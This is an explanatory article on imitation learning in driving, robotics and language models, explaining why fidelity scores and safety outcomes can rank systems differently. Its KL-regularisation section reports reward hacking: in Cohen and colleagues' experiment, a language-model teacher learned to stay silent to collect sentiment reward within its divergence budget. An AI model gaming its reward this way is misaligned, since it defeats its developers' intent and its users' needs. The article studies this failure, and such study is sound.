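# When imitation fidelity and safety outcome metrics disagree

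## What it means to copy a demonstration well and to act safely

Imitation learning is a family of methods that use recorded examples, called demonstrations, to train a machine to act. In each demonstration, a person or a trusted system does the task while instruments record the situation and the actions. Training turns a set of demonstrations into a policy, a rule that maps what the machine observes to its next action. Engineers build driving systems, robot arms and language models this way, partly because a demonstration can convey things that are hard to put into rules. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

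Evaluators can score such a policy on imitation fidelity, which is how closely its actions match the demonstrations, or on outcome safety, which is how rarely its actions lead to harm, near-harm or a breach of a safety rule. The two scores sometimes rank systems in opposite orders, so the system that copies a careful person more closely may be the less safe one. Anyone deciding which system to put on a road or in a kitchen therefore needs to know what each score measures.

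### Learning from demonstrations

In driving, the demonstrations are logs of human drivers. The public dataset nuScenes, for example, holds 1,000 recorded driving scenes. A driving policy, usually called a planner, takes in the scene at one moment and returns a path. On nuScenes, that path is typically six points, half a second apart, marking where the car should be over the next three seconds. Training moves those points towards the path the human driver took.

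In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) studied a low-cost robot arm that had to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. A person controlled the arm remotely for 225 demonstrations, which were recorded from two cameras and the arm's six joints.

Language models learn from written demonstrations. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers piece by piece. The answers can be plans for physical action. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026) described traffic scenes in words and trained a language model to reply with brief reasoning and then the coordinates of a path.

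The plainest training method in all three cases is behaviour cloning, which treats every recorded moment as an exercise with one right answer. For policies that output probabilities, Gao and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

Here *D* is the set of demonstrations, *h* is what the policy has observed so far, *g* is the task and *a* is the action the demonstrator took. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and π(*a* | *h*, *g*) is the probability it gives to that action. The loss is low when the policy gives the demonstrator's actions high probability, but the loss has no term for an action's consequences.

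### Measuring fidelity

For a driving plan the standard fidelity measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the recorded human one. *Learning Orientation Field for OSM-Guided Autonomous Navigation* (2025) gives the two common forms, an average over the whole path (ADE) and the distance at its end point (FDE):

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p_i - \hat{p}_i \rVert \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p_N - \hat{p}_N \rVert$$

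where *p* is the human's position at each of *N* points and *p̂* the planned one. Many driving papers report the same distance under the name L2. The unit is metres, and zero means a perfect copy.

The averaging method affects the reported error more than one would expect. *MOVER* (2026) reports nuScenes results under both common conventions. One averages the errors over the first second, the first two seconds and all three seconds, then takes the mean of those three averages. Earlier points count in more of these averages, so the six points have weights of 11, 11, 5, 5, 2 and 2 out of 36. The other convention averages only the errors at exactly one, two and three seconds. If a plan were perfect until its last point and 3.6 m off there, the first convention would give an error of 0.2 m and the second 1.2 m.

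Validation loss is the training objective computed on demonstrations kept out of training, so memorising answers doesn't help. Measuring it takes little extra work because the training code already computes it, but losses from different kinds of policy are not on the same scale. Cowling compared four policies. For one, the loss is the error in the predicted actions. For the other three, training adds random noise to a demonstrated action, and the loss measures how well the network removes the noise, not the quality of the action it finally outputs.

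Cowling therefore also measured step-by-step action error by running each policy as it would run on the robot and averaging the absolute difference between its output and the demonstrated action over all recorded frames, future steps and joints. This measure still doesn't compare policies perfectly, because errors grow with distance into the future, and one policy predicts 100 steps before its next observation while another predicts 24. When actions are discrete, such as "keep lane" or "change lane", the simpler counterpart is the share of steps at which the policy's action matches the demonstrator's.

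For text, evaluators use validation loss and also count how many words or short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. This count doesn't reflect how much a single word can change an answer's meaning. If the reference is "Do not mix bleach and ammonia", every word of "Do mix bleach and ammonia" appears in it, while the harmless "Keep those two cleaners apart" shares no words with it.

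### Measuring outcomes

An outcome measure counts what followed, or would have followed, from the actions. The simplest in driving is the collision rate. Afsharrad and colleagues compute it from recorded scenes by placing a box the size of the car at each planned point and checking whether it overlaps another object's box. A plan can avoid every other vehicle and still leave the road, so Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, added a second rate for planned paths that cross the road's edge. They also refined their overlap-checking grid from 0.5 m to 0.1 m, because a coarse grid can register collisions that would not happen.

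Safety on public roads is measured by crashes, and crashes with injuries, per distance driven. For language models, evaluators send a set of requests, some of them dangerous, and human or automated graders mark which answers could do harm. The usual measure for robots is a list of physical limits. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks simulated runs for contact forces above 200 newtons, carried objects tilted by more than 15 degrees, bystander objects pushed more than 5 mm out of place, and five other kinds of violation.

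Task success is also an outcome, and people easily mistake it for safety, but a robot can complete a task even if it slams a bottle into the shelf on its way to the right spot. Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on tabletop tasks. Fifteen succeeded in more than 90% of runs, yet each of those fifteen broke at least one safety limit in 18 to 28% of its runs. In kitchen tasks, between 38 and 56% of each policy's *successful* runs contained a violation. One tabletop policy beat another by 24.8 percentage points on success but was less safe, with 72.0% of its runs free of violations against 77.4% for the other. These percentages depend on where the limits are set. Moving a neighbouring object by 6 mm counts as unsafe here, though few people would call that harm. Fan and colleagues present the limits as stand-ins for use in simulation and do not claim that they certify any level of physical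 safety.

A good safety score also doesn't show that a robot can do the task, because a robot that does nothing breaks few rules. *SafeStage* (2026) divides the success rate into safe and unsafe successes, and warns that a low violation rate may only mean that the robot rarely acts, or fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. *MANIGUARD* (2026) calls a run "vacuous-safe" if the robot never engages with the task and so has no chance to break a rule. In one of its test conditions, all 165 runs were free of violations, but none completed the task. Evaluations should therefore report a success or progress score alongside the safety score.

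### What is scored, and where

Whether to score fidelity or outcomes is a separate choice from whether to test a policy in open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, the policy responds to recorded situations, and its actions do not change what it observes next. In a closed-loop test, the policy must respond to the situations its own actions produce.

Discussions often merge the two distinctions, because the most common open-loop number in driving is displacement error and the most common closed-loop number is a crash rate. Li and colleagues, for example, describe open-loop evaluation as treating human driving as the ground truth. But someone who compares displacement error on logs with crashes in simulation changes both at once, and cannot tell which change reversed the ranking. All four combinations exist, and the two less familiar ones come from public benchmarks. *NAVSIM* (2024)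 introduced a benchmark of that name for driving plans, and *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced one for simulated road users.

| | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Displacement error on recorded drives | Sim Agents realism score |
| Outcome | NAVSIM score | Crash rate in simulation or on the road |

In NAVSIM, the planner sees a recorded scene once and produces a four-second plan. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while all other traffic repeats its recorded motion, and computes a score from collisions, road boundaries, time to collision, comfort and progress. The test is open-loop because the planner cannot update its plan along the way. As *S2Planner* (2026) notes, the score therefore does not measure long drives among road users who react. It is still an outcome score, as the human driver's result shows.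 The recorded human path has zero displacement error by definition, but it scores 95% on the NAVSIM test scenes. The benchmark's developers had already removed every scene in which the human path scored below 80%, partly to remove faulty labels. On the unfiltered data it scores 91%.

The Sim Agents challenge reverses both choices. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, with every simulated road user observing the updated scene ten times a second. The score is high when the recorded future is likely, judging by the 32 simulated ones, on features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page describes this as testing how well the agents "imitate logged data". The score therefore rewards a realistic collision rate rather than the lowest possible one. Montali and colleagues explain that a plain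 collision rate cannot measure realism, because agents that stand still would bring it to zero.

Different fidelity measures can also rank the same entries differently. In the 2023 results, one entry had an average displacement error of 2.1 m and another had 3.9 m, but the second had the higher realism score. Several different futures can be equally realistic, while displacement error measures distance from only the recorded one.

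A policy can score higher for fidelity in closed-loop tests and still be less safe. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the policy with the best Sim Agents realism score, 0.755, had learned from 52 days of human driving. It collided more often than policies that scored 0.725 and had trained mostly among simulated copies of themselves. Realism and collisions were both measured in closed-loop tests, so the type of test cannot explain why the two rankings differ.

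The last cell holds the tests closest to what a passenger would care about. Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, counts a route as a success only if the car arrives in time and without a traffic violation, according to *DriveDPO* (2025). *PrismAD* (2026) uses another simulated test, which gives full marks for avoiding a crash and part marks for hitting something at a lower speed. The value of these results depends on the quality of the simulator. In their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit closed-loop simulation with measuring interaction and recovery, but not with establishing that the results carry over to real roads.

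The same grid fits the other two fields. For Cowling's arm, action error on held-out demonstrations measures fidelity in open loop, and letting the arm reach for a real ball tests the outcome in closed loop. For a language model, validation loss is open loop because it scores each word as a continuation of the *reference* answer, whereas a model in use continues from its own earlier words. In the driving plans of Afsharrad and colleagues, writing "12" for "1" in an early coordinate spoils the speed and direction that the later points have to agree with. To address this, they let a small model write its own answers and trained it, word by word, towards the probabilities that a larger and more capable model gave at the same places. This still trains for fidelity, though to a trusted system and in closed loop, since the small model continues from its own words.

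### Two plans and a cyclist

Imitation and safety scores can diverge widely in a single scene. In an invented example, a human driver comes up behind a cyclist and moves over to pass towards the end of the recording. Two planners each propose a path, and an evaluator compares both with the human's path at four points.

| | Distance from the human path (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
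| Plan A | 0, 0, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Hits the cyclist |
| Plan B | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Hits nothing |

Plan A follows the human almost exactly and then fails to move over. Plan B brakes early and stays behind the cyclist, so it falls further and further behind the human's car. Plan A's displacement error is 13 times smaller than Plan B's, but Plan B does better on collision count. The two kinds of disagreement between fidelity and outcome are *close but unsafe*, as in Plan A, and *distant but safe*, as in Plan B.

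Plan B will do badly on progress if the cyclist is slow and the planner never passes, and the evaluator should record that separately. NAVSIM's scoring would still rank the plans correctly, because an at-fault collision with a cyclist reduces the score for the scene to zero.

Averages make the problem harder to notice. Suppose each planner copies the human perfectly in 99 other scenes. Planner A then has a mean displacement error of 0.003 m and crashes in 1% of scenes, while Planner B has a mean error of 0.04 m and no crashes. A would rank first on a leaderboard sorted by displacement error, and both errors are so small that few readers would think to ask about the one scene where the planners differ.

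## Why a close copy can be unsafe and a safe system a poor copy

There are general reasons to expect reversals like the one between the two plans for passing a cyclist, though that pair alone may be unrepresentative. Some concern what happens to a policy after its first mistake, some concern what a fidelity score ignores, and one concerns the people who gave the demonstrations. Several of the arguments are mathematical worst cases, so their assumptions matter as much as their conclusions.

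### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Behaviour cloning shows a policy only the situations that its demonstrator got into. After one mistake the policy may face a situation that no demonstration covers, make a larger mistake there and drift further away. This is compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online*, state a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Take a task of *T* steps in which each step costs between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst harm). Let ε be the share of steps on which the policy π chooses a different action from the demonstrator π\*, in situations that the demonstrator meets. If *J* is the expected total cost of a run, then

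$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Until its first disagreement, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in familiar situations, and the chance of a disagreement anywhere in the run is at most *T*ε. In the worst case, every step after that has a cost of 1, which adds at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives the bound, *T*²ε. If a policy errs on one step in a thousand, its total cost over 100 steps can therefore be up to 10 higher than its demonstrator's. If one mistake didn't lead to others, the limit would be 0.1.

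Real tasks can come close to this limit. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction in which each output depends on the one before, so a mistake makes the following outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it. For the same ε and *T*, the formula they quote gives 4.7 wrong outputs per run.

A policy can do much better if it learns from its own situations. Let ε now be the disagreement rate in situations that the *policy* gets into. Suppose also that a single deviation adds at most *u* to the remaining cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

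$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The argument starts with a run in which the demonstrator makes every decision, and the policy then takes over one step at a time. Each handover changes the cost only if the policy and the demonstrator disagree at that step, and then by at most *u*. With *u* = 1 and the numbers above, the extra cost is at most 0.1.

How much the second bound improves on the first then depends on *u*. If the car has drifted 20 cm from the lane centre, a driver who takes over can steer back in a second or two, so *u* is small. It is larger if the car is already sliding towards a wall, because the driver can do little. In the worst case *u* is as large as *T*, and the second bound is no better than the first.

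Ross and colleagues built the training method DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) on this idea. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then runs, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these pairs to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of about *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The demonstrator must stay available throughout. For a car, that person would have to say what they would do in near-crashes that a half-trained policy had caused.

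Under the two bounds, a worse copy can have the better guarantee. Suppose that *u* = 1, that policy P disagrees with the demonstrator on 0.1% of the demonstrator's steps but has never learned to recover from mistakes, and that policy Q disagrees on 0.2% of steps everywhere, including in situations its own actions lead to. P has the better fidelity score, but over 100 steps the bounds limit Q's extra cost to 0.2 and P's only to 10.

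### How general the penalty is

For years the *T*² term was the standard theoretical case against plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is avoidable under certain conditions. They studied cloning with log loss, the training objective given earlier, and proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

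$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of demonstrations, *R* the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| the number of candidate policies. The length of the task appears nowhere. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, *R* = 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step earns its own reward, *R* grows with *T*, and the shortfall grows in proportion to *T* instead of its square.

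The proof uses the probability that the policy and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. Minimizing log loss directly reduces this probability, so the proof avoids the added error that would come from moving from the demonstrator's situations to the policy's.

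The bound assumes that one of the candidate policies is exactly the demonstrator's, that the policy uses the same parameters at every step (as nearly all practical systems do), and that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. People vary in how they act, and for demonstrators who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations must in the worst case grow with the square of the task's length if each step earns a reward. The first assumption also fails when a driver reacts to something the cameras miss. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, but the demonstrators were trained programs, not people. They expect plain imitation to sometimes be unstable in practice, and say that current theory is too coarse to explain when.

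Both bounds also depend on the policy choosing *exactly* the demonstrator's action most of the time. That makes sense for "keep lane" or the next word of an answer, but hardly for a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that a learner can recover a smooth rule to within 1/*n* from *n* perfect examples and still never output the exact number. Its ε is then 1, which makes Ross and Bagnell's bound uninformative.

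They went on to show that the trouble is more than a gap in the proofs. They constructed tasks that look harmless: disturbances die away exponentially, with or without the demonstrator in control, and the demonstrator follows a smooth, fixed rule. A learner can reach a small error ε<sub>n</sub> on the demonstrator's situations. Yet for any learner that produces "simple" policies, at least one of these tasks leads to an expected cost in use of at least

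$$C \cdot \min\{\,1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\,\}$$

Here *L* and *M* limit how sharply the policy's output can change, and *C* is a constant. The factor 1.05<sup>*T*</sup> is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200, but the second term caps the growth.

The construction has two physical systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps their own system stable, but the same behaviour would destabilise the other system, and the demonstrations do not show which system the learner is in. A policy that does nothing would be stable in both systems but would copy either demonstrator very poorly, which makes it an extreme example of the *distant but safe* case. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a task of this kind, zero or random inputs gave larger errors at first but later did better than every learned policy.

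This proves that such tasks exist but doesn't show how common they are. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and its shortfall did not grow with time. The lower bound applies to policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state and add at most a fixed kind of noise. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know the system's physics and can't experiment with it. Several common techniques fall outside the bound, including action chunking, in which a robot carries out several planned actions before it looks again, and diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point. Both reduced the error in the simulation. The bound also doesn't apply to plain cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. For systems that are unstable when left alone, however, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that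 no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

### Moments too rare to move an average

An average can hide a danger even if no mistake ever leads to another. Suppose one recorded frame in 100,000 is critical, say the moment when a child steps out from behind a van. At ten frames a second, that is one frame in just under three hours of driving. Suppose also that a policy loses 5 extra nats on each critical frame. A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural, and 5 nats mean that the policy gives the demonstrator's action about 1/148 of the probability that a better policy gives it. Where the better policy brakes with probability 0.9, this one brakes with probability 0.006. Its mean loss rises by

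$$\frac{5}{100{,}000} = 0.00005$$

Almost any other difference between the policies outweighs that. If the same policy keeps to the lane centre slightly more like a human and so improves by 0.0001 nats on ordinary frames, its validation loss is the lower of the two. An evaluator would also struggle to detect the original difference. If the loss on a single frame has a standard deviation of 1 nat, the mean over a million independent frames has a standard error of 0.001 nats, which is 20 times that difference. Testing both policies on the same frames cancels some of this noise, but neighbouring frames from one drive are far from independent, which makes the estimate less certain.

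The same is true of displacement error, as the 99 harmless scenes around the cyclist showed. Outcome scores can miss rare events too, since a test set without the child behind the van cannot record the collision. Their advantage is that they weight a collision as a collision, while a fidelity score weights it like any other poorly matched frame. An evaluator who knows which frames are critical can largely avoid the problem by reporting them separately, but it is hard to know which frames those are.

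### More than one right answer

A demonstration records one action, though several may have been fine. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *GUI-Libra* for software agents that operate phones and websites from screenshots. A user can often reach the same page through a menu or a search box, but the recording shows only one. They call a score based on matching the recording "partially verifiable" because a matching action is valid, but a different one may be too.

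They give an example with a single decision and three possible actions.

| | Demonstrated action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Match score | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Policy 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The match score doubles from Policy 1 to Policy 2, while the success rate drops from 90% to 50%. Policy 2 shifts 0.6 of the probability away from the valid action that earned no credit, adding 0.2 to the demonstrated action and 0.4 to the invalid one. The match score reflects only the increase for the demonstrated action.

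For longer tasks, Yang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the success rate *S* of a policy over *H* steps:

$$S \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

*M* is the match score, and η is the average probability that the policy gives to valid actions other than the demonstrated one. *C* is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a situation and how often the recordings contain it. The proof assumes that a task fails only if at least one action was invalid, and that the policy never reaches a situation missing from the recordings. With *H* = *C* = 1, the formula gives exactly 0.9 and 0.5 for the two policies. An evaluator who has only the recordings cannot measure η, and setting it to zero gives 0.2 and 0.4, which ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

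The limit also weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With *C* = 1 and a 5% chance of an invalid action at each step, it guarantees nothing after 20 steps. Yet if the steps were independent and a single invalid action made the task fail, the true success rate would still be 36%. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the success rate. It also concerns task success, not safety.

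When actions are continuous, averaging several safe actions can produce an unsafe one. Suppose half of all drivers pass a fallen branch 1 m to its left and half pass 1 m to its right. Training on squared error favours a path through the branch, which has a mean squared error of 1 m², compared with 2 m² for each safe path. Using average distance instead does not help much, because it is 1 m for all three paths. A policy that represents both options and picks one avoids this problem, which is the usual argument for diffusion policies.

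The problem is smaller when a situation has one right answer. If the instruction is to click a named button, matching the recording is nearly the same as succeeding.

### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also predict a demonstrator's actions from something that did not cause them. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two driving policies. The first is given a view of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the second is given only the road. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the first policy learns to brake when the light is on. But when that policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it has no cue to start braking. The second policy drives well despite having less information.

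Previous actions can play the same role as the light. In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 frames, a driver brakes once, for 50 frames. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver 99.8% of the time. A policy that watches the road but starts and stops braking three frames late is wrong on six frames and scores 99.4%. When the first policy drives, however, it repeats its own previous action, so it never starts to brake.

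Held-out demonstrations do not reveal the fault because the same driver produced them, so the false cue still works in them. De Haan and colleagues added a symbol for the previous action to the screen of the game Pong. A policy given this symbol had a lower validation loss but scored lower in play than one without it. They also cite earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy given the car's past path predicted held-out data better but crashed about twice as often. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the pattern as low open-loop loss with poor closed-loop performance.

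Removing the false cue requires information that recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They find the right subset by running the resulting policies and comparing their rewards, or by asking the demonstrator about situations where the policies disagree. With *n* inputs there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets, and the method needs inputs that already separate the scene into meaningful parts. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that the original tests used simplified environments with a deliberately added false cue. Its remedy works from recordings alone but targets only one cue, the previous action. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting state to find inputs they can safely hide, and they tested this on two small control problems.

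Researchers disagree about what to call the fault. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier work attributed the fault to a shift in the situations the policy faces, driven by feedback from its own actions, rather than to causal confusion. The two accounts overlap, since a false cue does no harm until the policy's own actions break the cue's link with the right action. The 2026 paper describes the problem as unsolved, with each known case needing its own fix or a demonstrator who can answer queries, as in DAgger. More data may not help where a policy can reproduce part of the target exactly by copying its input, because that shortcut solves the imitation problem perfectly.

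### Demonstrators who are unsafe themselves

Both bounds in Ross and colleagues' paper begin with *J*(π\*), the demonstrator's own cost. A perfect copy has ε = 0, so its cost equals the demonstrator's. If the recorded drivers follow other cars too closely, a policy that copies them without error will too. Foster and colleagues explicitly do not assume a good demonstrator. Their guarantee concerns the gap between the learned policy and whoever gave the demonstrations.

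The bounds also limit only how much worse than the demonstrator a policy can be, not how much better. Suppose a human driver incurs a cost of 2 over some route by tailgating, and a policy copies everything except the tailgating. Its disagreement rate may be high, because following distance affects nearly every frame, but its cost may be close to zero. Training experiments have measured the same conflict with recordings of people who break the speed limit.

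Most ways of differing from a competent driver are worse than the driver's own behavior, so distance from the demonstrator is not a sign of safety. Developers can also remove bad demonstrations before training. Close copying is most likely to be unsafe when the demonstrators share an unsafe habit, because filters that remove unusual behavior will miss it.

### Staying close to a model of a person

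Developers of language models often combine imitation with a reward. They first train a base model to imitate human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This penalty is a human anchor, and its usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\right]$$

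where π is the new policy and β the base model. To do for certain something that the base model does with probability *p* costs log(1/*p*) nats, so a budget of 10 nats covers behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Anything the base model gives zero probability stays impossible, because the cost would be infinite. That property makes the anchor attractive for safety.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that penalizing a policy's KL divergence from a base model offers much less protection when the base model only imitates the person whom developers trust. The policy can be close to the base model, and the base model close to the person, without the policy being close to the person. Suppose the person never takes some harmful action, and the base model, unsure, gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from person to model is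 about 0.01 nats, so the model is a close copy. A policy identical to the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the policy sometimes takes an action the person never would.

The paper's main theorem implies that more demonstrations barely help. It assumes the base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and doubles a hypothesis's initial weight for each bit by which its program is shorter. Any hypothesis that fits the data so far has a twin that behaves identically until some simple event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns near-maximal reward. Because the event hasn't occurred, no demonstration can distinguish the two, and the twin has less weight only because its program is longer. If the extra instructions took 20 bits (an invented figure), such twins would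 hold about a millionth of the predictor's total weight, and a policy could follow them for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the predictor of about 14 nats.

The bound depends on how briefly a program can describe the reward, the event and one further number. It doesn't depend directly on the amount of data or on how cautious the person who provided it was. More data leaves fewer simple unprecedented events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

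The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including an ideal predictor that no computer can run. It shows that a high-reward policy with a small divergence exists, but does not show that training would find it. Such a policy is a safety problem only if the reward is flawed so that near-maximal reward means bad behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues therefore tried Mixtral-8x7B. It played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They capped the agents' divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message tended to draw an empty reply, which was scored as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agents used most of their allowed divergence at the start to switch to this pattern. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added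 little divergence. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 would have a teacher who repeatedly met remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the base model's teaching over that of the 10-nat agents in 85% of cases.

The behavior in this experiment, a rude teacher, was not catastrophic, and the experiment was small. Cohen and colleagues did seven training runs and discarded one because it had learned to earn too little reward. They also did not test a claim their argument relies on, that policies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple. Still, the results show that per-token averages can be misleading. A total budget of 10 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (the word pieces that a model writes) is 0.04 nats per token, which looks negligible. In longer conversations with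 the same total budget, the average was even smaller, but silence was at least as frequent.

A LessWrong commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suspected that strange outputs with a low divergence would still look strange in a high-level summary, so comparing summaries might expose them, though this would need testing. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the *lowest* probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the true account of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as a limit on divergence from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator.

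Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that anchoring to a cloned policy can also make training slow and unstable. Yang and colleagues nevertheless recommend an anchor for their software agents, because it makes the match score a better guide to success. They show that if the divergence in each situation is at most *k* nats, the probability of any set of actions differs from its probability under the reference policy by at most √(*k*/2). With *k* = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' warning, because a limit that keeps an average score steady can still allow a rare disaster. Raising the probability of a harmful action from one in a million to one in a thousand requires less than 0.006 nats of divergence.

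## Driving systems compared on both kinds of score

A closer copy could be less safe for the reasons above, but finding out how often that happens requires scoring the same systems both ways. Driving researchers have done this since at least 2018, mostly in simulation, where crashes do no harm. They usually report how the two scores relate as a correlation, which is 1 when the scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only the rankings.

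### Steering error and completed trips

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The models imitated a program that knew the exact map and the position of every other road user. The program also controlled the throttle and brake, so the models only steered. The fidelity score was the mean squared error of the steering angle on recorded drives. Each model then attempted 25 trips in a town and weather it had not trained on.

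Among the half of the models with the lowest error, the correlation between error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Excluding the other half narrows the range of errors, which tends to weaken a correlation, but a developer would be choosing among the lower-error models anyway.

Changing the recorded data raised the correlation most. It rose to 0.54 when Codevilla and colleagues used recordings in which the demonstrator's steering had been disturbed, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras, facing 30 degrees to the left and right. A camera angled to the side shows roughly what the car would see after veering off course, so these recordings are closer to the situations a model's own mistakes lead to.

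Changing the error measure also helped. Using absolute error instead of squared error gave 0.61. Sorting each steering angle into left, straight or right and counting mismatches gave 0.65. Thresholded relative error, which counts the frames where the model is off by more than a set fraction of the demonstrator's angle, gave 0.64. This measure allows only small errors on nearly straight road but larger ones in sharp turns. Weighting errors by speed, or adding them up over successive frames, brought no further gain. That surprised the researchers, because a steady bias to one side takes a car off the road while random jitter mostly cancels out.

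They also checked whether a developer could use the error measures to choose the best driving model. They compared models on six design choices in each of two towns. The model with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 cases, and the model with the lowest thresholded relative error did so in 10. In one case where squared error failed, a model trained on a single camera and undisturbed driving had the lowest error in the new town but completed only 1 trip in 25. A model trained on disturbed driving had a slightly higher error and completed 5. The difference is uncertain with such small counts, but another pair of models differed far more. Their errors were similar, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The main visible difference in their steering was one large mistake in a turn, which was too brief to noticeably change the average error.

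The share of trips completed measures task success rather than safety, but in this study it correlated fairly closely (0.77) with the distance driven between infractions such as collisions.

### A planner that cannot see the road

The most cited warning about displacement error came from Li and colleagues, who tested a small network called Ego-MLP on nuScenes. Ego-MLP receives the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command, but no camera images. They compared it with two leading planners of the time, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed.

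| Planner | Displacement error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge crossed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| UniAD, cameras with no direct own-motion input | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

Ego-MLP matches the leading systems on displacement error and collisions, although it has no information about other cars. It crosses the road edge nearly twice as often as the full version of UniAD. The version of UniAD in the last row is three times as far from the human path as Ego-MLP and its planned paths hit other objects about twice as often, but it crosses the road edge less often. How the systems compare therefore depends on which outcome is measured, as well as on whether fidelity or outcomes are measured.

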